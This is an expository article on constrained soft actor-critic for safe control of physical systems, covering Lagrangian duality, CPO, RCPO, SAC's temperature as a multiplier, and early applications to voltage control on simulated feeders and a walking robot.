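# Constrained soft actor-critic for safe control of physical systems

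## Cost limits, Lagrange multipliers and soft actor-critic, up to 2018

Constrained soft actor-critic trains a controller by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit. The controller might switch voltage equipment in an electricity network or drive the joints of a walking robot. The reward measures how well it does the job, and the cost counts something the operator wants little of, such as out-of-range voltages or falls. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. It combines soft actor-critic (SAC), a 2018 learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, with the Lagrange multiplier, a much older optimisation tool that sets a penalty for each unit of cost and adjusts it until the limit holds. All the parts existed by the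 end of 2018, and researchers published the first combinations in 2019 and 2020, for simulated power feeders and for a walking robot.

### A reward, a cost and a limit

Reinforcement learning usually models a machine and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state s (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities). The controller picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a number, the reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the controller's rule: it gives, for every state, a probability for each possible action. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

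J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 100.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a second number to every step, the cost c(s, a), and fixes a cost limit d. The expected discounted sum of the costs is J_c(π), and the problem becomes:

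maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit on the expected total. A policy can therefore exceed a limit in some runs and still satisfy the constraint, if the cost is low enough in other runs.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference on CMDPs. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a theory for one controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which are more typical of communication networks than of robots. For small problems with known transition probabilities, the theory gives an exact solution. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method, which describes a policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time it spends on each pair of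 state and action. Reward and cost are then both weighted sums of these shares, so the CMDP becomes a linear program that standard software can solve. This method cannot be used when the state is a long list of real numbers and the exact transition probabilities are unknown, as is normal for a physical machine.

A designer could also subtract a fixed penalty w·c from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning, but w is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a weight to the behaviour it produces. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, encountered this problem with a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost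 for leaving a narrow strip. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned reward but incurred enormous costs, while a penalty of 5 kept its costs low but it never learned to earn reward.

A penalty weight that works well on one robot can fail on another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) penalised motor torque in six simulated robots. A weight of 0.1 gave the humanoid its highest reward of any setting they tried, though its torque stayed over the limit. The same weight left the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, with almost no reward.

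A limit is easier to specify than a penalty in the reward because it is in the same units as the quantity being limited. An engineer may well know that a motor can run hot for a quarter of the time, but hardly anyone knows how many points of reward to subtract for each minute it runs hot, and that number changes whenever somebody rescales the reward.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian brings the penalty back, but with a weight that the algorithm finds for itself:

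L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed policy, the minimum of L over λ depends on whether the policy meets the limit. If it does, the bracket is zero or negative, and the minimum is J_r(π), at λ = 0. If it doesn't, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ grows. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum over λ is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

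The dual problem reverses the order, maximizing over policies first. For a fixed λ, g(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy reaches. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so finding this maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The dual problem is then to find the λ that minimizes g(λ). For the best allowed policy, L is at least the policy's return for every λ, so g(λ) is never below the best constrained return. Any difference between the smallest g(λ) and that return is the duality gap.

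The function g is the upper edge of a family of straight lines in λ, one for each policy, and so it is convex: it has no false bottoms. Its slope at λ is d minus the cost of the policy that is best at that λ. Going downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises when cost is over the limit and falls when cost is under it, never below zero. The common name for this rule is dual ascent, from textbooks that state the original problem as a minimisation.

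At the solution, λ(J_c − d) = 0, so either the cost is exactly at the limit or λ is zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. If λ were positive while the cost was below the limit, lowering λ would lower g further, so λ would not yet minimize g. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. A high final value means that the policy gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost by one unit.

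A motor with two speeds illustrates all of this. Running fast earns a reward of 1 per step and incurs a cost of 1, which could represent heat. Running slowly earns 0.4 per step and incurs no cost. The average cost must not exceed 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals and their limit are 100 times the per-step averages, so the example can use averages.

Let p be the share of steps at the fast speed. The motor earns 0.4 + 0.6p and costs p, so the best it can do is p = 0.25, for an average reward of 0.55. The Lagrangian is

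L = 0.4 + 0.25λ + (0.6 − λ)p

When λ is below 0.6, more speed always raises L, so the best policy is to run fast all the time, and g(λ) = 1 − 0.75λ. When λ is above 0.6, the best policy is to run slowly all the time, and g(λ) = 0.4 + 0.25λ. The two lines meet at λ = 0.6, where g = 0.55. This equals the constrained optimum, so the motor problem has no duality gap. This value of λ is also the reward that one more fast step would add, so loosening the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the reward by 0.006.

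The solution is a mixture of two speeds, which is typical. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proved that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness, so one constraint requires at most one extra action.

At λ = 0.6, the correct multiplier, both speeds give the same L. Running fast all the time therefore also maximises L, so the multiplier alone does not determine the right policy. Dual ascent does not find that policy either, because it keeps switching between the two speeds. While λ is below 0.6, the learner runs the motor fast, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.75, and λ rises by 0.75η per update. Above 0.6, the learner runs the motor slowly and λ falls by 0.25η per update. In the long run the motor runs fast in one update in four, so the average cost over many updates equals the limit, but the policy at any single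 update is either over the limit or needlessly slow. Oscillation of this kind is also a problem in the full-scale algorithms.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Standard duality results apply to problems with a concave objective, but a policy's return is not a concave function of the policy. It was therefore unclear for some time whether algorithms that adjust λ were converging to the right answer. Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the limit (Slater's condition). A policy that always runs the motor slowly meets the second condition.

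The proof uses occupation measures, which record the share of time a policy spends on each state and action. For any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures, there is a third policy that produces it, and that policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original two. If the original policies are the best ones under a strict and a loose cost limit, the third meets the averaged limit and earns the averaged reward. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. The duality theorem requires only this concavity and Slater's condition.

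This result is about all possible policies. A neural network represents only some of them, and for that case Paternain and colleagues give a bound. Suppose the network can imitate any policy to within ε, where ε is the summed difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Then the dual optimum falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB)·ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tightened limit. For the motor with γ = 0.99 this comes to 160ε, against a best total of 55. An error of 0.01 is harmless. An error of 0.3 makes the bound nearly as large as the thing it bounds.

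Real networks can easily fail to meet that condition. According to the paper's discussion, the usual network outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so it is not a universal approximator of policies. For example, a bell curve over motor speeds cannot put a quarter of its probability on one speed and the rest on another.

The bound also concerns only the value, and doesn't provide a policy that achieves it. Suppose the motor's controller has to pick one speed and keep it. The dual optimum is still 0.55, the same as in the unrestricted problem, but the only constant-speed controller within the limit runs slowly and earns 0.4. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that, with no duality gap, constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning apart from the search for the multipliers. In the motor example, however, we still have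 to find the mixture after finding the multiplier.

The convergence proof of Paternain and colleagues assumes that, for every λ, the reinforcement learner solves the inner maximisation to within a fixed distance δ of the best possible policy, and the final error includes all of δ. For neural networks, this assumption is supported only by experience. They illustrated the effect in a small grid world with a safe bridge and a shorter unsafe one, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update, it shrank more slowly, toward a neighbourhood of zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, left larger gaps, and the coarsest learned nothing useful.

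Finally, the theorem assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities, but a designer may want the limit to hold for every machine in a range, new or worn. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds, and finds a duality gap above zero. The gap is zero when the two bounds are equal.

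The theorem shows that the multiplier approach has the right objective, assuming perfect learning, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will stay within the limit after a particular training run.

### Constrained policy optimization and reward constrained policy optimization

Two methods brought CMDPs to neural-network policies before SAC entered the picture. They differ mainly in how they treat the multiplier.

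Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit throughout training. At each update, it runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average in that state. It then looks for the new policy with the largest expected reward advantage, subject to the predicted cost being at most d and the new policy staying inside a "trust region" around the old one. The trust region limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to at most δ. This limit is needed because the estimates come from states that the old policy visited, so they become less reliable the more the new policy differs from it.

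Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of parameters takes too much computation. CPO instead uses linear approximations of the reward and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. This leaves a small problem in the multipliers, which the algorithm solves at every update. A line search then checks the result. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the algorithm uses the whole update to reduce the cost.

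The method comes with a guarantee on the cost after each update:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which make the second term about 5,600 times ε, while the cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. The guarantee is therefore almost useless numerically, but it justifies the form of the update.

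In practice CPO did much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps but learned λ gradually by dual ascent. CPO held the cost near the limit on all the simulated tasks. The primal-dual method usually settled near the limit eventually, but strayed from it during training. For example, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but reduced reward considerably. The cost curves mostly show a padded cost, which includes a predicted risk of entering unsafe states soon, because the algorithms constrained that quantity. CPO takes more computation than a plain Lagrangian method, but later work still uses its approach; *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026)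 builds on the same update.

Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), from Tessler and colleagues, makes dual ascent convenient by feeding the penalised reward r − λc to an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. In such an algorithm, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates future reward. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and λ slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly constant while each faster one learns. Tessler and colleagues proved that if every policy that locally minimises the training signal for cost is within the limit, the process converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one available.

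Their robot experiments capped average motor torque at 25% and compared the learned multiplier with fixed penalties. Each cell gives torque, then reward.

| Simulated robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26.0%, 1138.5 |
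| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

The swimmer and half-cheetah results support learning the multiplier, since the fixed penalty ruined both. But three of the six robots still finished slightly over the cap, which Tessler and colleagues call near feasible. The walker met the cap and earned a reward of 3364 without any penalty, so by complementary slackness its correct multiplier is zero. RCPO should have found that policy or one as good, but it ended with less than a fifth of the reward. The ant finished far under the cap and below its unpenalised reward, which again suggests that the multiplier was too high. RCPO can therefore converge to a policy that meets the cap but earns much less reward than another allowed policy would.

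### Why on-policy learning needs so much data

CPO is an on-policy method, and so was the learner that Tessler and colleagues used for their robots. On-policy methods improve the policy using averages over the states and actions that the current policy produces. Each update changes the policy, so the old batch no longer represents it and the algorithm has to collect another. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) name this as a main reason deep reinforcement learning takes so many samples. Nearly every update needs new samples, and harder tasks need both more updates and more samples per update.

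In the CPO experiments, each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps, and the ant that learned to run at around update 350 had by then taken some 35 million steps. A simulator can run that many given enough time. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, at roughly 80,000 steps an hour, and at that pace 35 million steps would take 18 days without a break. The tasks differ, so this is only an order of magnitude, but it suggests why people wanted a learner that reuses old data for physical machines. Longer training also gives a machine more chances to break something.

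Using SAC, the Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours, with no simulation beforehand. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when SAC received the valve's position directly. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, had earlier taken 7.4 hours on the same task.

### How soft actor-critic works

SAC changes the objective before it changes anything else. At every state the policy earns its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

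maximise E[ Σ γᵗ (r + α·H) ]

H is the entropy of the policy in that state, the average of −log π(a|s). It rises as the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The temperature α sets how much reward each unit of entropy adds. This bonus keeps the policy exploring, and when two actions are equally good, the policy continues to use both.

Training alternates between acting and learning. The policy draws an action, the machine carries it out, and the algorithm stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, where s′ is the next state. The algorithm then learns from random batches of old and new transitions. It can reuse old transitions because each one records that action a in state s led to reward r and state s′, which remains true whichever policy chose the action.

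From these transitions SAC trains its critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward and entropy bonuses after taking action a in state s. For each transition the current policy draws a fresh action a′ for the next state, and the critic moves toward the target

y = r + γ[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

This is the soft Bellman backup, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. "Soft" refers to the entropy term. Because a′ is sampled from the current policy, the critic learns the value of that policy rather than of the older policies that filled the buffer.

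SAC takes two precautions when training the critic. A policy trained to choose actions with high Q will also favor actions whose Q is overestimated, and the backup then passes the error on to earlier states. SAC therefore trains two critics separately and uses the lower of their two estimates, since both are less likely than one to overestimate the same action. Haarnoja and colleagues could train even a 21-dimensional simulated humanoid with a single critic, but learning was considerably faster with two. The target y also depends on the network being trained, so each update changes the target. To slow this change, SAC computes y with target networks, which are copies of the critics whose weights follow the originals slowly. Each new target weight is τ times the current weight plus (1 − τ) times the old target weight, where τ is small.

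The actor, finally, minimises the loss

E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) ]

over states from the buffer and actions from the current policy. A low loss means high value and high entropy together. If the actor could represent any distribution, the minimum would give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so that better actions are more likely, and more sharply so when α is small. In practice the actor outputs a bell curve, and the algorithm writes the action as a function of the state and a random draw of noise. The action then varies smoothly with the actor's weights, and the slope of Q tells the actor directly which way to shift.

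### The temperature is already a multiplier

The first version of SAC, also from 2018, left α to the user, and performance depended on it heavily. A value that suits one task fails on another with larger rewards, and even within one task the right value drifts as the policy improves. It is the difficulty of the fixed penalty again, and Haarnoja and colleagues resolved it the same way. They asked for the highest return subject to a minimum average entropy H̄ at each time step, and formed the Lagrangian:

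expected reward + α(H − H̄)

Compare this with J_r − λ(J_c − d). Take log π(a|s) as the cost, so that the expected cost is −H; set the limit to −H̄ and write α for λ. The two expressions coincide. The temperature is the price of predictability, and its update is dual ascent:

α ← max(0, α + η(H̄ − H))

When the policy becomes more predictable than the target allows, α rises. When it is more random than necessary, α falls.

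Haarnoja and colleagues derive the rule for updating α backwards from the last time step, where duality holds exactly, and then drop the dependence on time to get one α for the whole task. In theory, α should change only once the policy is optimal for the current α, but SAC takes a single gradient step on each instead. The known convergence results for this shortcut require convexity, which neural networks lack, and the researchers say they rely on it working in practice. It worked on their simulated benchmarks without tuning α for each task.

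In the motor example, if heat is ignored, running fast is worth 0.6 more than running slowly. The entropy of the choice between the two speeds can be at most 0.69. With a target of 0.56, the policy has to run fast three quarters of the time and slowly otherwise, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.55. For continuous actions, the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, as *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution is negative whenever the distribution is narrow enough. A target of −1 per dimension corresponds to an even spread over a bit less than a fifth of a range from −1 to 1.

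*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) reworks the derivation step by step and finds that the soft Bellman backup should include a term, −αH̄, that the published version omits. The paper argues that the omission distorts exploration and shows an effect on a pendulum task, with one random seed. The algebra looks right, but the practical effect is less clear. For a given α, the missing term is the same for every state and action, so in a task that never ends it shifts all values equally and does not change the choice of action. It could matter where an episode can end early, because a longer episode then accumulates more of the constant.

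Zhan and colleagues raise a more practical objection. The critic's target contains α, so every change of temperature moves the values the critic is learning. They also note that SAC constrains entropy one step at a time and ignores future entropy. They therefore add a separate critic for future entropy and set an entropy budget for the whole trajectory. Adding this to a stronger relative of SAC raised the average final return on a simulated humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542, with one extra setting that they chose differently for two of the eight tasks. A cost limit has to account for the future from the start, because J_c is a sum over future steps. The entropy of the current step can be computed directly from the policy, but an off-policy learner needs a separate critic to estimate J_c.

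Entropy also changes how the motor responds to the price of heat. Fix α at 0.1 and bring back λ. Running fast now scores 1 − λ against 0.4, and the policy that maximises score plus entropy bonus runs fast with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 0.6)/0.1))

With the entropy bonus, the share of time the motor runs fast falls gradually as λ increases, instead of changing abruptly at λ = 0.6. The share is 73% at λ = 0.5, half at 0.6, and about 12% at 0.8. It meets the limit of 0.25 at λ ≈ 0.71, with the same reward of 0.55 as before. λ must exceed 0.6 by 0.11, which is 0.1 times the logarithm of 3, to offset the entropy bonus, which favors an even split. The right value of λ now selects the right policy, and dual ascent with small enough steps can converge to it.

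A smaller α makes the slope steeper. At α = 0.01, the probability of running fast drops from 73% to 27% as λ goes from 0.59 to 0.61, so the motor is nearly back to flipping between its two speeds. The correct λ also depends on α, because it equals 0.6 + 1.1α. When an algorithm adjusts both at the same time, the correct λ therefore shifts with every change in α.

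## The first constrained soft actor-critic algorithms, 2019 and 2020

SAC already adjusts one Lagrange multiplier, the temperature α, by dual ascent. To respect a cost limit, it needs a second multiplier, λ, and a critic that estimates future cost. Two research groups added both at nearly the same time. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, called the method constrained soft actor-critic and tested it on simulated electricity feeders. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used it to train a real four-legged robot. The method is also known as SAC-Lagrangian. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, credit it to Ha and colleagues and note that OpenAI published code with a similar approach.

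In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. On Safety Gym, their new set of simulated robot tasks, they were surprised to find that on-policy algorithms with a learned multiplier did better than CPO. A multiplier is also easy to add to SAC, since it only adds a term to the actor's loss.

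### The training loop

An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) gives the losses of SAC-Lagrangian in full. The loop below uses SAC's usual pair of reward critics.

1. **Collect data.** The policy draws an action, the machine carries it out, and the algorithm stores the transition (s, a, r, c, s′) in the replay buffer. The only change from SAC is the extra number c.
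2. **Update the reward critics.** For a random batch of stored transitions, the current policy draws a new action a′ in each next state, and both critics move toward r + γ[ min Q_r(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ].
3. **Update the cost critic.** It moves toward c + γQ_c(s′, a′). This target has no entropy term, because the bonus for randomness belongs with the reward.
4. **Update the actor.** It takes a step that lowers the average of α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a) over stored states, with actions from the current policy.
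5. **Update the temperature.** This works exactly as in plain SAC.
6. **Update the multiplier.** Dual ascent moves λ up or down, using an estimate of the policy's cost.
7. **Update the target networks.** The slow copies of the critics move a little toward the originals.

In the actor's loss, the multiplier λ sets how much future cost counts against future reward. Suppose that in some state, one action is expected to bring 2 more units of future reward than another and 1 more unit of future cost. The first action is better by 1 at λ = 1 but worse by 1 at λ = 3, where the policy shifts toward the alternative. Neither critic's target contains λ, so a change in λ affects the actor at its next update, without any relearning of values.

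Implementations differ in how they keep the multiplier λ from becoming negative. *Guided Safe Exploration* passes an unrestricted number through the function log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, sets λ to zero whenever an update would make it negative. It also divides the actor's whole loss by 1 + λ, which doesn't move the minimum but stops a large λ from producing very large gradients.

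Implementations also differ in how they handle errors in the cost critic. SAC takes the lower of two reward estimates to guard against overestimation. For costs, the danger is underestimation, because the actor learns to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Wang and colleagues therefore train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, while OmniSafe's actor uses a single cost critic. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses SAC-Lagrangian as a baseline, reports a run in which the cost critic drifted to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the reward collapsed. The actor had been minimising λQ_c, which had no lower bound. The remedy was to forbid cost estimates below zero.

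### What drives the multiplier

Step 6 needs an estimate of the current policy's cost. Published versions of the algorithm use three different estimates, and each enforces a different constraint.

Yang and colleagues use the cost critic to decide when to raise λ. They draw states from the replay buffer, select an action in each with the current policy, and raise λ if the average Q_c exceeds d. This takes very little computation and can be done at every gradient step. But a CMDP limits the expected cost from the start of an episode, whereas the buffer holds states from every stage of it. *Guided Safe Exploration* has the same mismatch, since its formal problem limits the cost from initial states but its loss for the multiplier averages over all stored states.

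Ha and colleagues update the multiplier λ using the immediate value of the constraint, averaged over stored steps. Their safety critic, which estimates future constraint values, appears in the actor's loss but not in this update. λ therefore depends on how unsafe the stored steps were, not on what might follow them.

OmniSafe updates λ using the cost of recent episodes. After a warm-up period, its code takes the mean total cost per episode from the training log, subtracts the limit, and adds η times the result to λ. FSRL, another open-source library, also takes the cost from its training statistics, but adjusts λ with a control rule that responds to the cost's history and trend as well as its current level. Measured episode costs contain no critic error and are undiscounted, which is how most people would state a limit. But they arrive only when an episode ends, and an average over a few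 episodes is noisy.

An example with two policies shows how far these estimates can diverge. Episodes last 100 steps, γ = 0.99, and each policy incurs a single cost of 1 per episode, one on the first step and the other on the last. The critic is perfect, and each policy is evaluated with a buffer filled by that policy.

| Quantity | Cost on first step | Cost on last step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost from the start, J_c | 1.00 | 0.37 |
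| Cost critic, averaged over stored states | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Immediate cost, averaged over stored steps | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total cost per episode | 1 | 1 |

If the limit on J_c is 0.5, the policy with the early cost exceeds it and the policy with the late cost doesn't. An update from the averaged critic lowers λ for the first policy and raises it for the second, which is wrong in both cases. The immediate cost and the episode total don't distinguish between the two policies. In a task that runs indefinitely without episodes, such as the two-speed motor, the estimates no longer disagree, because each is the average cost per step multiplied by a constant.

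Old data causes a separate problem. Suppose the motor ran fast early in training and now runs slowly, and the buffer holds equal numbers of steps at each speed. The average stored cost is 0.5, twice the limit of 0.25, so an update based on stored costs keeps raising λ even though the current policy incurs no cost. The cost critic avoids this mistake because it evaluates actions sampled from the current policy. But it still evaluates them in old states, so if a robot fell often in its first hour, the average still includes the expected cost from positions the robot no longer gets into.

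*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in preliminary experiments, the multipliers overshot significantly and had trouble settling when the algorithm updated them very often on a large set of mostly old samples. Using only fresh samples would leave one sample for each update of λ, because SAC normally updates after every step of the machine. Freezing the policy until enough samples have come in gives a better estimate but loses much of SAC's speed.

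The limit must also be in the same units as the estimate. Wang and colleagues give the conversion for a discounted sum. If each step may cost at most c̄, then over T steps the discounted total may be at most

c̄ · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

They control a feeder hourly and treat a week as one episode, so T = 168. With γ = 0.99, the factor that converts a per-step limit into a discounted sum is about 81.5. A limit of one voltage violation per hour would therefore become 81.5, rather than the undiscounted total of 168. The error from skipping this conversion grows with the length of the episode. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is 0.025 per step, or about 2.5 as a discounted sum, so comparing the cost critic directly with 25 would allow a cost of about 250 per episode.

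OmniSafe can use the limit of 25 unchanged, because it compares the limit with the cost of whole episodes. Its benchmark page, *Off-Policy Algorithms*, gives results for SAC-Lagrangian at that limit on ten simulated tasks. The mean cost was under 25 on nine of them, whereas plain SAC had exceeded 900 on several. But on seven of the ten tasks the standard deviation was larger than the mean. For a one-legged hopper the cost was 20 ± 28, so some evaluations were far above the limit even though the mean was below it. The half-cheetah ended with a cost of exactly zero, using none of the allowed cost.

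Researchers still mix these arrangements. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* updates λ using episode costs, once per completed episode for running tasks and at every gradient step after the first 100,000 steps for navigation tasks. It caps λ at 100 in both. Algorithms labeled "SAC-Lagrangian" in results tables can therefore enforce somewhat different limits.

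### Voltage control on simulated feeders

A distribution feeder carries electricity from a substation to its customers, and voltage drops along the way. Operators correct the drop with transformers whose turns ratio they can change in steps, called taps, and with capacitor banks they can switch on or off. Volt-VAR control is the task of choosing these settings to keep voltages in range while limiting energy losses and equipment wear from switching. Utilities mostly compute the settings from a model of the network. Wang and colleagues noted that regional utilities have difficulty keeping such models accurate and proposed learning the settings from experience instead.

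Each step of the CMDP is one hour. The state consists of the real and reactive power at each node, the current tap positions and the time. An action sets every device to a new position. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which is $40 per megawatt-hour of lost energy plus 10 cents per tap change. The safety cost is the number of nodes whose voltage is too high or too low.

The actions are discrete, which standard SAC does not handle. On the largest feeder, four transformers with 11 positions each and four capacitors with two each give 234,256 possible combinations. Wang and colleagues built a policy network with a separate group of outputs for each device, so it needs only 52 outputs. They also encoded the order of the taps by making the scores of neighbouring positions share all but one of their terms, so experience with one tap setting also affects the settings next to it.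 Because SAC's usual gradient doesn't exist for discrete choices, the algorithm instead raises the probability of sampled actions that did better than the average for their state.

The algorithm uses nine networks. Four estimate the value of the combined reward r − λc (two action-value critics, one state-value network and its slow copy), four do the same for the cost alone, and one is the policy. The algorithm uses the cost networks only to update λ, and the actor learns only from the combined critics. This is a drawback compared with the training loop above, because each change of λ leaves the combined critics slightly out of date. Wang and colleagues used a step size of only 0.00001 for λ, which probably kept the effect minor.

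#### A limit of zero

The experiments set both the cost limit and the initial value of the multiplier λ to zero. From there, λ could almost only rise, because a count of violations is never negative, so the estimated cost can fall below the limit only through an error in the neural network. The algorithm also adds an entropy term to the estimated cost, and this term is never negative for discrete actions. On the smallest feeder, a completely random policy would have enough entropy to raise λ by as much as 1 over 10,000 updates, even if no voltage ever left its range.

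So λ acted more like a penalty that grows until violations nearly stop than a multiplier that settles at an equilibrium value. The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires a policy strictly under the limit, and no policy can have fewer than zero violations. Wang and colleagues rely instead on the convergence result for reward constrained policy optimization. If training ends at a policy that breaks the limit, they suggest starting again with a larger initial λ, which brings back some of the manual tuning that the multiplier was meant to replace.

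#### Results on three feeders

Wang and colleagues tested on three standard feeder models from the engineering association IEEE, with 4, 34 and 123 buses (connection points). They scaled a year of hourly smart-meter readings from London households to fit these feeders. They kept ten random weeks for testing and trained on the rest, with five random seeds.

Each cell below gives voltage violations per week, then weekly operating cost in dollars. The costs for CPO, the deep Q-network and the two optimisers exclude the $1 charge per violation that the published averages include.

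| Method | 4-bus | 34-bus | 123-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, learned multiplier | 0.18, 126.40 | 0.06, 42.33 | 0, 57.43 |
| SAC, no penalty | 1020, 112.92 | 1815.20, 36.50 | 340.80, 53.67 |
| SAC, fixed penalty of 0.1 | 69.33, 125.49 | 10.62, 39.92 | 7.94, 58.19 |
| SAC, fixed penalty of 1 | 0.27, 128.03 | 0.58, 45.31 | 0, 59.10 |
| CPO | 9.6, 129.67 | 27.34, 44.44 | 1.12, 67.76 |
| Deep Q-network | 10.6, 129.62 | 630.40, 49.69 | no result |
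| Optimiser, one hour at a time | 0, 133.26 | 0, 44.51 | 0, 66.99 |
| Optimiser, 24 hours ahead | 0, 122.86 | no result | no result |

The learned multiplier nearly eliminated violations, and those that remained averaged well under 1% of the nominal voltage. CPO did clearly worse on both violations and operating cost on every feeder.

The difference in data was larger still. On the 4-bus feeder, the new algorithm settled after about 10,000 samples and CPO after about 500,000. At one sample per hour, the new algorithm would need a little over a year of data and CPO about 57 years. The deep Q-network, which uses a replay buffer but no multiplier, also needed only about 10,000 samples, so the saving comes from reusing old data, not from how the algorithm enforces the limit. However, the Q-network must compare all combinations of device settings, and on the 123-bus feeder it couldn't finish one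 round of training in ten hours.

The optimisers are the tougher benchmark, because they had an exact model of the network and knew the future load. The one that planned 24 hours ahead ran the 4-bus feeder for 3% less than the learned policy, without violations, so a utility with a good model of a small feeder would have had little reason to switch. On the larger feeders, the 24-hour optimiser couldn't solve a single step in four hours. The hour-by-hour optimiser worked on all three feeders, but it ignores how a tap change affects later hours, and the learned policy beat it by 14% on the 123-bus feeder.

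The learned multiplier had a slight advantage over the fixed penalty of 1. Its operating costs were 1.3%, 6.6% and 2.8% lower, and violations were rare with both. Wang and colleagues give no error ranges for this comparison and tried only three penalties, spaced far apart.

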